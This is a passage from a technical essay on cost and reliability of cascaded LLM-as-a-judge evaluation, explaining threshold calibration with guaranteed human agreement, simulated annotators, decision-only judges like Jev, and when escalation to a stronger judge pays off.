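Even so, the programs agreed with the labels on 78.1% of pairs across five datasets. GPT-4.1 agreed on 87.7% and GPT-5, with extended reasoning, on 85.7%. The programs judged 439 pairs a second on a desktop processor, while GPT-4.1 judged about two a second through its API. All these accuracies are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers removed ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. GPT-4 supplied the labels for two of the five datasets.

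The same experiment tested small open models that had not been trained as judges. One of them, Qwen2.5 14B, did much better than the programs. It agreed with the labels on 87.8% of pairs, level with GPT-4.1, and ran on a single graphics card. In 2023, evaluators had to fine-tune a model of that size to get reasonable verdicts, but by 2026 a prompt was enough for these datasets.

The best-known cost figure is for training labels. Huang, Qiu and Sala used 20,000 pairs from the Prometheus data to train reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. They estimate that GPT-4's labels for those pairs cost $363.97, while having Claude write the 80 programs cost $7.21. On new pairs from the same source, the reward model trained on the programs' labels was right 92.2% of the time, and the one trained on GPT-4's labels 97.2%. On RewardBench, a broader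 test, the model trained on the programs' labels did better, with 55.8% against 52.2%. Guessing gives about 50% there, so neither model was much use outside the Prometheus data.

The fifty-fold saving also depends on comparing the programs with an expensive old model. At GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.0002 for a typical verdict, labelling 20,000 pairs would cost about $4, less than the programs did. The programs cost the same however many pairs they label, so they are cheaper only on larger jobs.

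Programs are easier to inspect and correct than a language model. They score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the verdict. But adding headings, bullet points and emojis to an answer changed 23% of their verdicts. After a coding agent edited the programs to remove bonuses for such formatting, the figure fell to 14%.

PAJAMA can also pass uncertain pairs to a language model. When the programs sent their least certain 42% to OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, accuracy was 82.2%, slightly above OLMo's 81.6% on its own. Sending the same share to Qwen2.5 14B gave 84.8%, 3 points below using Qwen for every pair. Adding a weak first judge can improve on the accuracy of a second judge of similar quality, but it reduces accuracy when the second judge is much better.

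### Errors on the items that matter

These experiments mostly report average accuracy, which can stay high while a judge fails on a small group of important items. For example, on the half of the safety comparisons where JudgeLM was most confident, it was wrong 5% to 8% of the time, depending on the version of the confidence measure. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on about 1% of the whole set. A cascade accepts JudgeLM's confident verdicts without checking them, so a better second judge would not remove those errors.

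No study set an acceptable error rate in advance and then checked that the cheap judge stayed within it on new material. The studies also provide little evidence on whether a substitute would preserve the leaderboard order of closely matched models, since the only direct test of a ranking covered about nine models. To find out, an evaluator would need trusted labels for a sample of both the confident and the doubtful verdicts.

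## A cheap judge first, with a guaranteed rate of human agreement

Suppose the cheap judge in a two-judge cascade costs *c* per item, the strong judge costs *s*, and a share *e* of the items goes on to the strong judge. The expected cost is:

cost per item = *c* + *e* × *s*

Using the strong judge for everything costs *s* per item, so the cascade saves money as long as *e* stays below the break-even rate:

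break-even *e* = 1 − *c*/*s*

A typical verdict costs 0.02 cents with GPT-6 Luna and 1.6 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. Luna could therefore pass up to 98.75% of items on to Astra before the cascade cost more than using Astra alone. If the cheap judge cost half as much as the strong one, the break-even rate would be 50%.

The accuracy of the cascade is a weighted sum:

accuracy = (1 − *e*) × (cheap judge's accuracy on the items it keeps) + *e* × (strong judge's accuracy on the items it receives)

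Neither figure is the judge's overall accuracy, because the cheap judge keeps mostly easy items and the strong judge receives mostly hard ones. In an invented example, Luna keeps 60% of the items and is right on 90% of them, while Astra is right on 70% of the rest. The cascade's accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%. If Astra would be right on 92% of the items Luna kept, its accuracy on all items would be 83.2%. The cascade is then 1.2 points less accurate than Astra alone, but it costs 0.66 cents per item instead of 1.6. Judging a million pairs in both orders would cost $13,200 instead of $32,000.

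The evaluator can measure the cost by running the cascade, but needs human labels to measure how often the cheap judge is wrong on the items it keeps. CascadedEval set no limit on those errors.

### Choosing the threshold

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) describe selective evaluation, in which a judge gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold. They choose the threshold so that these verdicts agree with people at a rate the user sets in advance. If even the last judge in the cascade is unsure, the item stays undecided. Coverage is the share of items that receive a verdict.

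The user picks two numbers. The risk level α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, so an 85% target means α = 15%. The error level δ is the acceptable chance of missing the target because the sample of human labels happened to be misleading. Jung and colleagues set δ to 10%. For a threshold λ, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

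The procedure for one judge has five steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of about 500 items with human verdicts. If several people judged an item, use the majority verdict.
2. Run the judge on these items and record its verdicts and confidence.
3. Start with a strict threshold. Count the items that reach it (*n*) and the disagreements with people among them (*k*).
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.
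5. If the bound is no higher than α, try a slightly looser threshold. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

The upper bound is the largest rate *R* that is still reasonably compatible with seeing so few disagreements:

upper bound = largest *R* for which P(Bin(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ

Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of disagreements among *n* items if each item has probability *R* of being a disagreement. The bound is exact because it uses this binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation.

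Here is an invented example with α = 15% and δ = 10%.

| Confidence at least | Items | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 3 | 5.0% | 10.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 120 | 10 | 8.3% | 12.5% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 200 | 22 | 11.0% | 14.4% | Pass |
| 0.70 | 300 | 40 | 13.3% | 16.2% | Fail |

The judge would use a threshold of 0.80. At 0.70, the observed disagreement rate is still below 15%, but 300 items are too few to rule out a true rate above 15%. The starting threshold must also cover enough items, since 14 items with no disagreements still give an upper bound just over 15%.

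Testing thresholds in a fixed order protects against lucky results. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if it first passes the strictest bad one, and the chance of that is at most δ. If an evaluator instead tried fifty thresholds in any order and kept the best, each one would be another chance to be misled by luck.

A cascade repeats the procedure for each judge, using only the calibration items that the earlier judges left undecided. It also divides δ equally among the judges. The cascade's overall rate of disagreement is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can't exceed α unless at least one judge's rate does. With three judges and a δ of 10%, each judge has at most a 3.3% chance of exceeding α, so the cascade has at most a 10% chance.

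Dividing δ makes each test stricter. If the true disagreement rate were 15%, a sample of 200 items would contain 22 or fewer disagreements about 6% of the time. That is below 10% but above 3.3%, so the threshold of 0.80 would fail in a three-judge cascade. The judge would have to use 0.90 and would settle 120 of the calibration items instead of 200.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that leaves fewer items undecided. It keeps the error rate below α on average over many possible calibration sets, but the threshold from any one set may miss that target. The method accepts a threshold if *k* is at most α × *n* − 1. In the example, 0.70 would pass because 40 is less than 0.15 × 300 − 1 = 44. This guarantee may suit someone who runs many separate evaluations, but a team that calibrates once and relies on the result for a year has more reason to want the stricter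 one.

Both guarantees cover the accepted verdicts as a whole. A cascade with 85% agreement could reach 90% on casual conversation and only 70% on code. An evaluator who needs 85% on code must calibrate on code separately.

### Simulated annotators

The guarantee works with any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves many items undecided. The simplest measure is the probability the judge assigns to its verdict. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human majority on 72.4% of a set of AlpacaEval comparisons, but its probabilities differed from the actual rate of agreement by 21.7 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave nearly the same error, 21.5 points.

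Jung and colleagues point out that a judge can be about as accurate as one person and still overestimate how many other people would agree. The probability a model assigns to the letter A measures how consistently it would choose A, which may be almost every time even if a third of people prefer B. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found the same problem in the newer judges GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which mostly gave confidence of 90% to 100% but were right much less often.

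*Trust or Escalate* addresses this by simulating several annotators with different tastes. For each one, the model sees up to five comparisons with one person's verdicts and predicts that person's verdict on a new item. The method repeats this with up to five people's examples and averages the probabilities. If the five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.68, whereas a single prompt might have given 0.95. If a dataset has only one human verdict per item, each simulated annotator sees a different set of examples instead.

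On AlpacaEval, this cut GPT-4 Turbo's average calibration error from 21.7 points to 9.5. It also made confidence better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 0.642 to 0.723, and that of Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 0.457, worse than guessing, to 0.632.

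How well a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones matters more here than how well calibrated it is. If a judge reports 99% confidence when it should report 80%, the calibration set leads to a higher threshold. But if right and wrong verdicts have the same confidence, no threshold can separate them.

The human verdicts in the examples may not be the main reason for the improvement. As a control, Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the same examples with random verdicts. On AlpacaEval, this still cut the calibration error to 11.3 points and raised AUROC to 0.705, which is most of the gain from real verdicts. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries, random verdicts also produced most of the gain in calibration but almost none of the gain in separation. Averaging over different prompts therefore seems to reduce overconfidence whether or not the examples reflect real people's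 preferences.

Badshah and colleagues tested simulated annotators with two small Qwen2.5 judges on three datasets. In all six cases, simulated annotators gave better calibration than the judge's plain probability but were worse at separating correct judgments from incorrect ones. On Chatbot Arena, the larger judge's AUROC was 0.608 with simulated annotators and 0.697 without. This version counted the five annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities, so confidence could take only three values, which may explain the poor separation. Their own method averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers, so a judge that favours one position no longer looks confident merely because of the order. It reached an AUROC of 0.744 with two calls.

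Confidence also predicts human agreement less well when the judge chooses among many answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, checked whether stricter confidence thresholds gave higher agreement with people. For Qwen2.5 72B on TL;DR, the share of threshold pairs in the wrong order rose from 14% with five candidate summaries to 34% with twenty. Random order would give about 50%. They propose making a shortlist first and then choosing from it. The success rates of the two steps multiply, so a shortlist that contains the preferred answer 95% of the time and a final choice that is right 90% of the time guarantee only 85.5% agreement.

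### Results with GPT-4 as the last judge

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on about 5,200 Chatbot Arena comparisons. They drew 500 items for calibration, tested on the others, and repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits. With an 85% target, the results were:

| Method | Items decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo on everything | 100% | 0% |
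| GPT-4 Turbo, accepting confidence of 85% or more | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three-judge cascade with the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row gives the results when an evaluator assumes the model's confidence is accurate. In the third row, the threshold just met the target on the calibration set, so it missed the target on new items nearly half the time. The upper bound adds the safety margin that the third row's method lacks.

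The cascade did about as well on the other two datasets. On TL;DR, it met a 90% target for human agreement in 90.8% of runs and gave a verdict on 55.7% of items. On the test set from Auto-J, one of the fine-tuned judges from 2023, it met an 80% target in 90.2% of runs but gave a verdict on only 42.6% of items. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 63.2% of that set, possibly because the human verdicts included ties.

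GPT-4 Turbo gave 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts on Chatbot Arena at the 85% target. The cascade used this expensive judge on more than 17.5% of items, because every undecided item also had to go through it first. The later version of the paper, *Trust or Escalate* (2025), gives enough detail to work out how many items reached GPT-4 Turbo. The figures below are shares of all items.

| Target | Decided by the two cheap judges | Decided by GPT-4 Turbo | Undecided | Reached GPT-4 Turbo |
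|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 69.7% | 9.4% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| 85% | 52.1% | 11.1% | 36.8% | 47.9% |
| 90% | 35.4% | 12.7% | 51.9% | 64.6% |

At the 85% agreement target, GPT-4 Turbo evaluated nearly half the items but left three quarters of those undecided because its confidence was too low. A stricter target raises the cost and leaves more items undecided.

With a low target, the cascade can agree with people less often than GPT-4 Turbo does alone. At the 75% target, it agreed with people 75.2% of the time, compared with about 78% for GPT-4 Turbo. This is because the procedure selects the loosest threshold that passes, which lets disagreement rise to about the level the user allows.

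### What the cascade cost

Each simulated annotator needs its own call, so the cost depends heavily on the number of annotators. These are the results at the 85% target, where a cost of 1 means judging every item with a single GPT-4 Turbo call.

| Simulated annotators | Items decided | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 0.655 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 1.288 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 1.920 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 2.849 |

The main results above used five simulated annotators, which made the cascade 2.85 times as expensive as one GPT-4 Turbo call per item. Jung and colleagues report a saving of about 40% because they compare the cascade with GPT-4 Turbo also run five times. Few evaluators would choose that baseline, since the four extra calls raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people only from 77.8% to 78.5%.

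One simulated annotator is the better choice here, because using five costs more than four times as much and decides only 2.3% more of the items. With one, the confidence is the model's probability given a few examples, and there is nothing to average. The averaging that gives the method its name therefore added little to the cascade.

The single GPT-4 Turbo call in this comparison used the same long prompt, including the examples. Without the examples, the call would be cheaper, and the cascade would save less or nothing. Prompt caching would narrow the difference.

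With a target of 80% human agreement and one simulated annotator, the paper's cascade cost 21.5% as much as GPT-4 Turbo. It returned a judgment on 77.6% of items and met the target in 90.5% of runs, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4 Turbo alone.

The reported cost of 21.5% of the baseline looks too low. GPT-4 Turbo had to read the 22.4% of items that the cascade left undecided, which alone should cost 22.4% of the baseline. It also read the items it did decide, about 9% of the total in the version with five simulated annotators. The true cost was probably at least a third of the baseline, which is still a large saving but well short of the 78.5% in the paper.

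A cascade without GPT-4 Turbo used Mistral 7B, the larger open model Mixtral 8x7B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It met the 80% target in 90.8% of runs, decided 68.3% of items and cost 12.6% of the baseline. The cost figure includes only payments to OpenAI and excludes the hardware for the two open models. This cascade reached the same agreement as the stronger one by leaving more items undecided, which suits an evaluator who doesn't need a verdict on every item.

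### The undecided items

An average over the decided items can differ from the average over all items, because the undecided items are not a random sample. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human verdicts on each of 600 Chatbot Arena items and measured the share of people who agreed with the majority. With a 90% target, this share averaged 90.2% for decided items and 81.5% for undecided ones. The two groups barely differed in how much an item's answers varied in length or how much wording they shared. The judges' low confidence on the undecided items therefore seems to reflect real disagreement among people.

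Suppose the cascade decides 63.2% of the items, and model X beats model Y on 70% of those. If the two models are even on the rest, X's true win rate is about 63%. If nothing is known about the rest, it could be anywhere from 44% to 81%.

People did prefer one answer on many of the undecided items, so it would also be wrong to count them all as ties. On average, the majority on these items included 81.5% of the people judging. If people had chosen by tossing coins, it would have included 75% with three people and 69% with four or five.

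If every item needs a verdict, someone has to judge the ones the cascade leaves undecided. *Trust or Escalate* gives the example of evaluating a million pairs. At the 85% target, the cascade would leave 368,000 of them for people, which would cost about $221,000 at 60 cents a vote, far more than the $32,000 it would cost to have Astra judge all million pairs in both orders. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a cheaper step for questions of fact. When the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web, and it leaves the item undecided only if its confidence is still too low. An evaluator who needs only an average score can correct the judge with a much smaller sample of human labels.

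### Calibration on one set of models, testing on another

The guarantee assumes that the calibration items and the new items come from the same source. This is often untrue, because the labelled answers come from old models and evaluators want to judge new ones.

Jung and colleagues tested this by splitting the Chatbot Arena items into two groups with no models in common, then calibrating on one group and testing on the other. The cascade still met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs, but coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. It met a 90% target in 90.7% of runs, and coverage fell from 48.1% to 31.8%.

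This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild. The researchers divided the models at random, so neither group was systematically better, and both answered questions from visitors to the same website in the same period. A new generation of models could differ much more. In Li's study of software repairs, judges were more lenient with stronger agents, and similar leniency toward newer models would make an old threshold too loose. Moving to a new task is also risky. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task carries over to another.

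### A test with newer judges

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) could not reliably reproduce the 90% success rate in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They ran the same method on four datasets with two cascades of open models, each ending with GPT-oss-120B. The cascades using simulated annotators met an 85% target for human agreement in 37.0% to 90.8% of runs, and only two of the eight combinations of cascade and dataset reached 90%. Both cascades did worst on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. A small network trained to predict agreement from the judge's probabilities raised the success rate in all eight combinations, but six were still below 90%.

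Jin and colleagues blame the assumption that agreement rises steadily with confidence, and their charts show that it often does not. But breaking this assumption should reduce only coverage, because the strictest threshold with true agreement below the target still has to pass a test on labelled items. It should pass at most 10% of the time, however badly confidence tracks agreement. Random variation in the test items can add some failures when true agreement is close to the target, but would not normally push the success rate below half. A more likely cause is a difference in how they applied the procedure, or between the calibration and test items.

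The original results are also puzzling, because agreement was closer to the target than it should have been. At the 85% target, it averaged about 86%, and the best of the 1,000 runs reached 87.3%. The cascade decided 63.2% of items, or 316 of the 500 calibration items. Even if one judge had decided all 316 with the full 10% error level, the bound would have allowed at most 38 disagreements, which means at least 88% agreement. Dividing the error level among three judges makes the limit stricter. Agreement is usually slightly lower on new items than on calibration items, but some of the 1,000 runs should still have been well above 88%. The researchers may have used more labels or a looser bound than they describe.

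Neither puzzle affects the mathematics of the guarantee, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a particular program meets the guarantee. The evaluator can check directly by having people label a fresh sample of the decided items. With 300 labels, an agreement rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 4 points.

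## Later tests of cheap first-pass judges

The GPT-4 cascades used ordinary chat models as their cheap judges. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe introduced Jev, a model that only makes decisions and doesn't generate text. A user sends it some text, a question and the permitted answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. For example, if the question is whether a passage supports a claim, Jev might return 0.93 for "supported", 0.05 for "contradicted" and 0.02 for "unknown". The highest probability can serve as the confidence score used to decide whether to escalate.

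Decision-only judges like this are cheap because they generate no text. TypeSafe charged $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so a verdict on 1,000 tokens cost about 0.004 cents, a fifth of what the same verdict cost with GPT-6 Luna. But these judges give the evaluator no explanation to check, and they can't work through a problem in writing before answering.

### Jev against sixteen other judges

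*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with fourteen language models and two reward models. The language models had to give a verdict and probabilities without an explanation, as Jev does, though the reasoning models could reason first. The main comparison was with GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra was the most expensive judge in the study, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.1 points higher on the public benchmarks at half the price.

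| Task | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Whether evidence supports an answer (HaluEval) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Whether a final answer matches a reference | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Which of two difficult answers is correct (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| Subtle errors, both answers in the same style (RM-Bench) | 85.4% | 91.8% |
| Subtle errors, wrong answer more elaborate (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 90.1% |

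A thousand verdicts cost 4.4 cents from Jev and $12.18 from GPT-6, so Jev cost 0.36% as much. Jev's median response time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6. The acknowledgements list funding from a US government institute and Carnegie Mellon University, and API credits from OpenAI, but no support from TypeSafe.

The tie on ordinary preference slightly overstates Jev's performance relative to GPT-6. In a subset of the data, a team member who could not see the labels or the verdicts rechecked the items that either judge had got wrong. On 400 ordinary pairs, GPT-6 led by 3 points under the corrected labels. On JudgeBench, the recheck supported GPT-6 in 57 of 69 disputes and Jev in one.

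Jev did well when the correct verdict was evident from the text, but badly when it had to work the verdict out. Jev and GPT-6 both scored at least 99% on pairs of programs with a visible bug, but Jev scored 21 points lower than GPT-6 on programming problems where the judge had to trace what the code would do. On logic puzzles, Jev scored 68.4% and GPT-6 scored 95.9%.

A controlled comparison by Subramanian suggests that most of this gap comes from the lack of reasoning. Kev-4B, a small decision-only judge, scored 68.3% on JudgeBench when it checked each answer against a list of questions. A language model of the same size scored 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% with it. But reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

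A stronger model can reason through a question once and give its answer to a cheaper judge as a reference. When GPT-5.6 wrote a reference answer for each JudgeBench question, Jev's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, close to the 93.1% that GPT-5.6 scored with reasoning. This is especially cheap when many answers share a reference. Grading sixteen answers to one question cost half a cent with Jev, compared with 8.3 cents with GPT-5.6. But on RewardBench 2, where many questions have no single right answer, references lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%.

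Elaborate writing misled Jev even when neither answer needed much derivation. On chat questions from RM-Bench, Jev scored 10.1 points higher than GPT-6 when the better answer was more elaborate, but 9.1 points lower when the worse answer was more elaborate. A test set in which the good answers are usually the elaborate ones would hide this weakness.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a multilingual test. Jev matched human preferences more often than GPT-6.1 (74.6% versus 72.0%) but was 6.5 points worse at verifying answers. GPT-6.1 cost 37 times as much over the whole evaluation.

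Without a reference, neither cheap nor expensive judges reliably identified false statements in general prose. On 200 such responses, Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels for false statements only 54% to 56% of the time, about the same as guessing, yet their average confidence was 0.91 to 0.96.

### A cascade that starts with Jev

Li and colleagues then put Jev first in a cascade and GPT-6 second. Jev judges each pair in both orders, and the cascade averages its two probabilities for each answer. If the higher average is at least 0.9, the cascade accepts Jev's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the pair without access to Jev's verdict. For example, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.85 for A average 0.91, so the cascade accepts A. With 0.97 and 0.75, the average is 0.86, and the pair goes to GPT-6.

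The researchers used 96 labelled pairs to choose the threshold of 0.9, the loosest one that lowered accuracy by at most two points compared with GPT-6. They then tested it unchanged on 1,610 other pairs.

| Test set | Pairs | Escalated | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Fee, as share of GPT-6's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 24.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench | 270 | 64.8% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 66.8% |
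| Both | 1,610 | 31.5% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41.4% |

On JudgeBench the cascade kept 99.1% of GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a third of the fee. An earlier version of the paper, which used the same rule on 510 of the 1,610 pairs, reported 99.4% of GPT-6's accuracy for 56.8% of its fee. More than half of those 510 pairs came from JudgeBench, compared with 17% of the full set. The overall saving therefore depends heavily on the share of hard pairs in the test set.

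The cascade beat GPT-6 on RewardBench by 17 pairs, but I would not give that lead much weight. It comes from pairs where Jev made a different choice from GPT-6 with high confidence and the benchmark's label matched Jev's choice. When a person rechecked disagreements on this benchmark, GPT-6 was right more often than Jev, so some of the lead may come from wrong labels.

A small labelled sample can also produce a bad threshold. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the same rule set the threshold at 0.7 because the sample of 96 pairs included only 32 from JudgeBench. The resulting cascade gained 0.8 points on RewardBench and lost 4.8 on JudgeBench.

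Li and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter rule. For each labelled item, let *d* be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. With *n* items, a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, a threshold passes if:

*m* − 1.645 × *s*/√*n* ≥ −0.02

The subtracted term accounts for chance in a small sample, as the upper bound did in *Trust or Escalate*. But this rule limits the loss relative to GPT-6, so it doesn't guarantee agreement with people if GPT-6 is wrong.

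The researchers tested the stricter rule on 570 new pairs from two sources where Jev was weak, using 100 labelled pairs from each source to set the threshold. On one source, a threshold of 0.9 lost two of the 100 pairs. The lower bound was −4.3 points, so the threshold was raised to 0.95. On the new pairs, the cascade scored 90.2%, the same as GPT-6, while Jev alone scored 76.1%. The cascade escalated 74% of the pairs and cost 75.5% as much as GPT-6.

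A cheap first judge saves little money if most of its verdicts have to be escalated. When GPT-4.1 mini replaced Jev as the first judge, the cascade could accept only 8.1% of JudgeBench verdicts without escalating, and the cascade cost 98.3% as much as GPT-6.

Subramanian's results with other models are similar. A cascade with Jev or Perplexity's decision-only judge first and Claude Opus 5.5 second matched Opus on LLMBar after escalating 17% of pairs. On JudgeBench, it was still 2 points behind after escalating 60%. *PoQ-Judge* (2026) reports a cascade that cut costs by 72.7% with a modest loss of quality, although the paper's results were much stronger on question answering than on summaries.

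### When both judges make the same mistakes

These cascades mostly aimed to match a strong judge for less money. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tests whether a cascade can beat the best judge available. The researchers collected 5,003 criterion-level judgments with human labels in nine sets, including chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and dialogues. Two decision-only judges (Jev and Perplexity's Decider) and three cheap language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) graded them all. The researchers declare no incentives from TypeSafe, Perplexity or their competitors.

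When the language models graded one criterion at a time, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best model for less than half that model's cost on seven of the nine sets. With thresholds chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, the cascade beat the best single judge, which was sometimes Jev, on three sets by at most 1.5 points and trailed it on six by up to 7.3 points. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results raised the largest gain to only 2 points.

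The invented example below has 100 items. The cheap judge decides 60 itself and passes the other 40 to the strong judge. The strong judge makes 15 errors in either case, but on different items.

| | Judges make different mistakes | Judges make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge's errors on the 60 items it keeps | 3 | 3 |
| Strong judge's errors on those 60 items | 6 | 3 |
| Strong judge's errors on the other 40 items | 9 | 12 |
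| Strong judge alone, correct verdicts | 85 | 85 |
| Cascade, correct verdicts | 88 | 85 |

A cascade can be more accurate than its strong judge only on the items the cheap judge keeps, because the strong judge decides the rest. In the left column, the cheap judge avoids six of the strong judge's errors and adds three of its own. In the right column, both judges are wrong on the same three items, so the cascade is no more accurate than the strong judge alone, but it still saves the cost of 60 strong verdicts.

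The real judges were much closer to the right-hand column. The researchers looked up the three language models' verdicts on Jev's 84 most confident errors from seven of the sets. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%. A cascade keeps the first judge's confident verdicts, including errors like these. Each company's more expensive model did little better, with 94.8% of verdicts repeating Jev's errors.

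Some of these errors may reflect problems with the labels or the criteria. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The essay raters may also have followed conventions that the judges never saw. They put 36.3% of essay scores in the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the language models put more than 4.2% there. Sending those essays to another judge that rarely uses the top two levels would change little. A clearer rubric or a few graded examples might help more, but the study did not test that.

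In the JudgeBench data from Li and colleagues, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors, so escalation was well worth its cost there. A reasoning model can work out the right answers to those questions. But when the task is to predict how a person would apply a rubric, more reasoning may lead to the same wrong score.

### Signals for escalation

A cascade also needs a way to choose which verdicts a second judge should check. One option is to use the probability of the chosen label, which a decision-only judge provides at no extra cost. Another is to ask for several scores and escalate if they vary. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this with eight scores per answer from GPT-5.4 mini. The table compares how well the two signals separate right verdicts from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

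| Signal | Task | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's label probability | Ordinary preference | 0.88 | Li and colleagues |
| Jev's label probability | Evidence-based factuality | 0.83 | Li and colleagues |
| Jev's label probability | Difficult correctness | 0.75 | Li and colleagues |
| Jev's label probability | General prose without a reference | 0.50 | Li and colleagues |
| Jev's confidence | Rubric scores, six of seven sets | 0.57 to 0.70 | *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* |
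| Variation across eight scores | Choosing the best of four answers | 0.60 | Lail and Markham |

The tasks differ, so the table can't prove that label probability is always the better signal. But variation can't reveal a mistake that the judge repeats in all eight outputs, and measuring it requires eight outputs instead of one.

Much of the variation in scores is also noise that averaging removes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models repeatedly scored answers to 29 questions, and differences between scores for the same question made up 44.7% of the variance. For each model separately, noise accounted for 42% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. The combined figure is probably higher because it also includes the difference in how strictly the two models score.

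In Lail and Markham's tests, averaging the small model's eight scores was cheaper and 4.3 points more accurate than making extra calls to the full GPT-5.4 when those scores varied. Escalating this way reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the cost of single GPT-5.4 scores. It did poorly partly because the judge scored each of the four answers separately, and rescoring only some of them rarely changed which one came first.

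Disagreement within a panel is a third possible signal. Li and colleagues counted how many of thirteen other judges got each item wrong. On items that all thirteen got right, Jev and GPT-6 both scored nearly 100%. On items that six to nine got wrong, GPT-6 scored 15 points higher than Jev, so a stronger judge was most useful when the panel was divided. But on the 311 items that at least ten judges got wrong, Jev and GPT-6 both scored 9.6%. Disagreement can't flag an error when most of the panel agrees on the same wrong answer, although many of the labels on those items were doubtful.

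In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) used a labelled sample to decide which judges to use for each group of items. The groups can depend on a classifier's output or on disagreement among judges already used. Their main safety test used a classifier on about 300 responses from JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to make models produce harmful content.

| Policy | Accuracy | Judge calls per item |
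|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 83.5% | 1 |
| Cascade, calling another judge when uncertain | 83.8% | 1.43 |
| Extra judges for groups chosen by the classifier | 85.3% | 2.29 |
| All seven judges, with trained weights | 84.5% | 7 |

Each test used about 149 responses, so the 1.5-point lead over the cascade, averaged over ten random splits, is about two responses. The call count also excludes calls to the classifier, a GPT-4 model whose verdicts came with the dataset. An evaluator who had to run the classifier would make 3.29 calls per item.

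The same method did better on LLMBar, with 73.3% accuracy from 3.46 calls, compared with 66.9% from all seven judges. But there it sorted pairs by the benchmark's own labels for whether a pair is natural or designed to mislead, which someone grading new answers would not have.

Agreement between near-identical judges is weak evidence. When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar panel, the average squared error of a jury that weighted judges by reliability rose from 0.206 to 0.286. Their own method ignored the copies because the copies added no information.

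### Filtering for rare bad outputs

An evaluator looking for rare bad outputs, such as instructions for a crime, may use a filter instead of a cascade, so that only suspicious outputs go to the strong judge.

Recall is the share of the bad items that the system finds. For a two-stage filter it is:

overall recall = first stage's recall × second stage's recall on the bad items it receives

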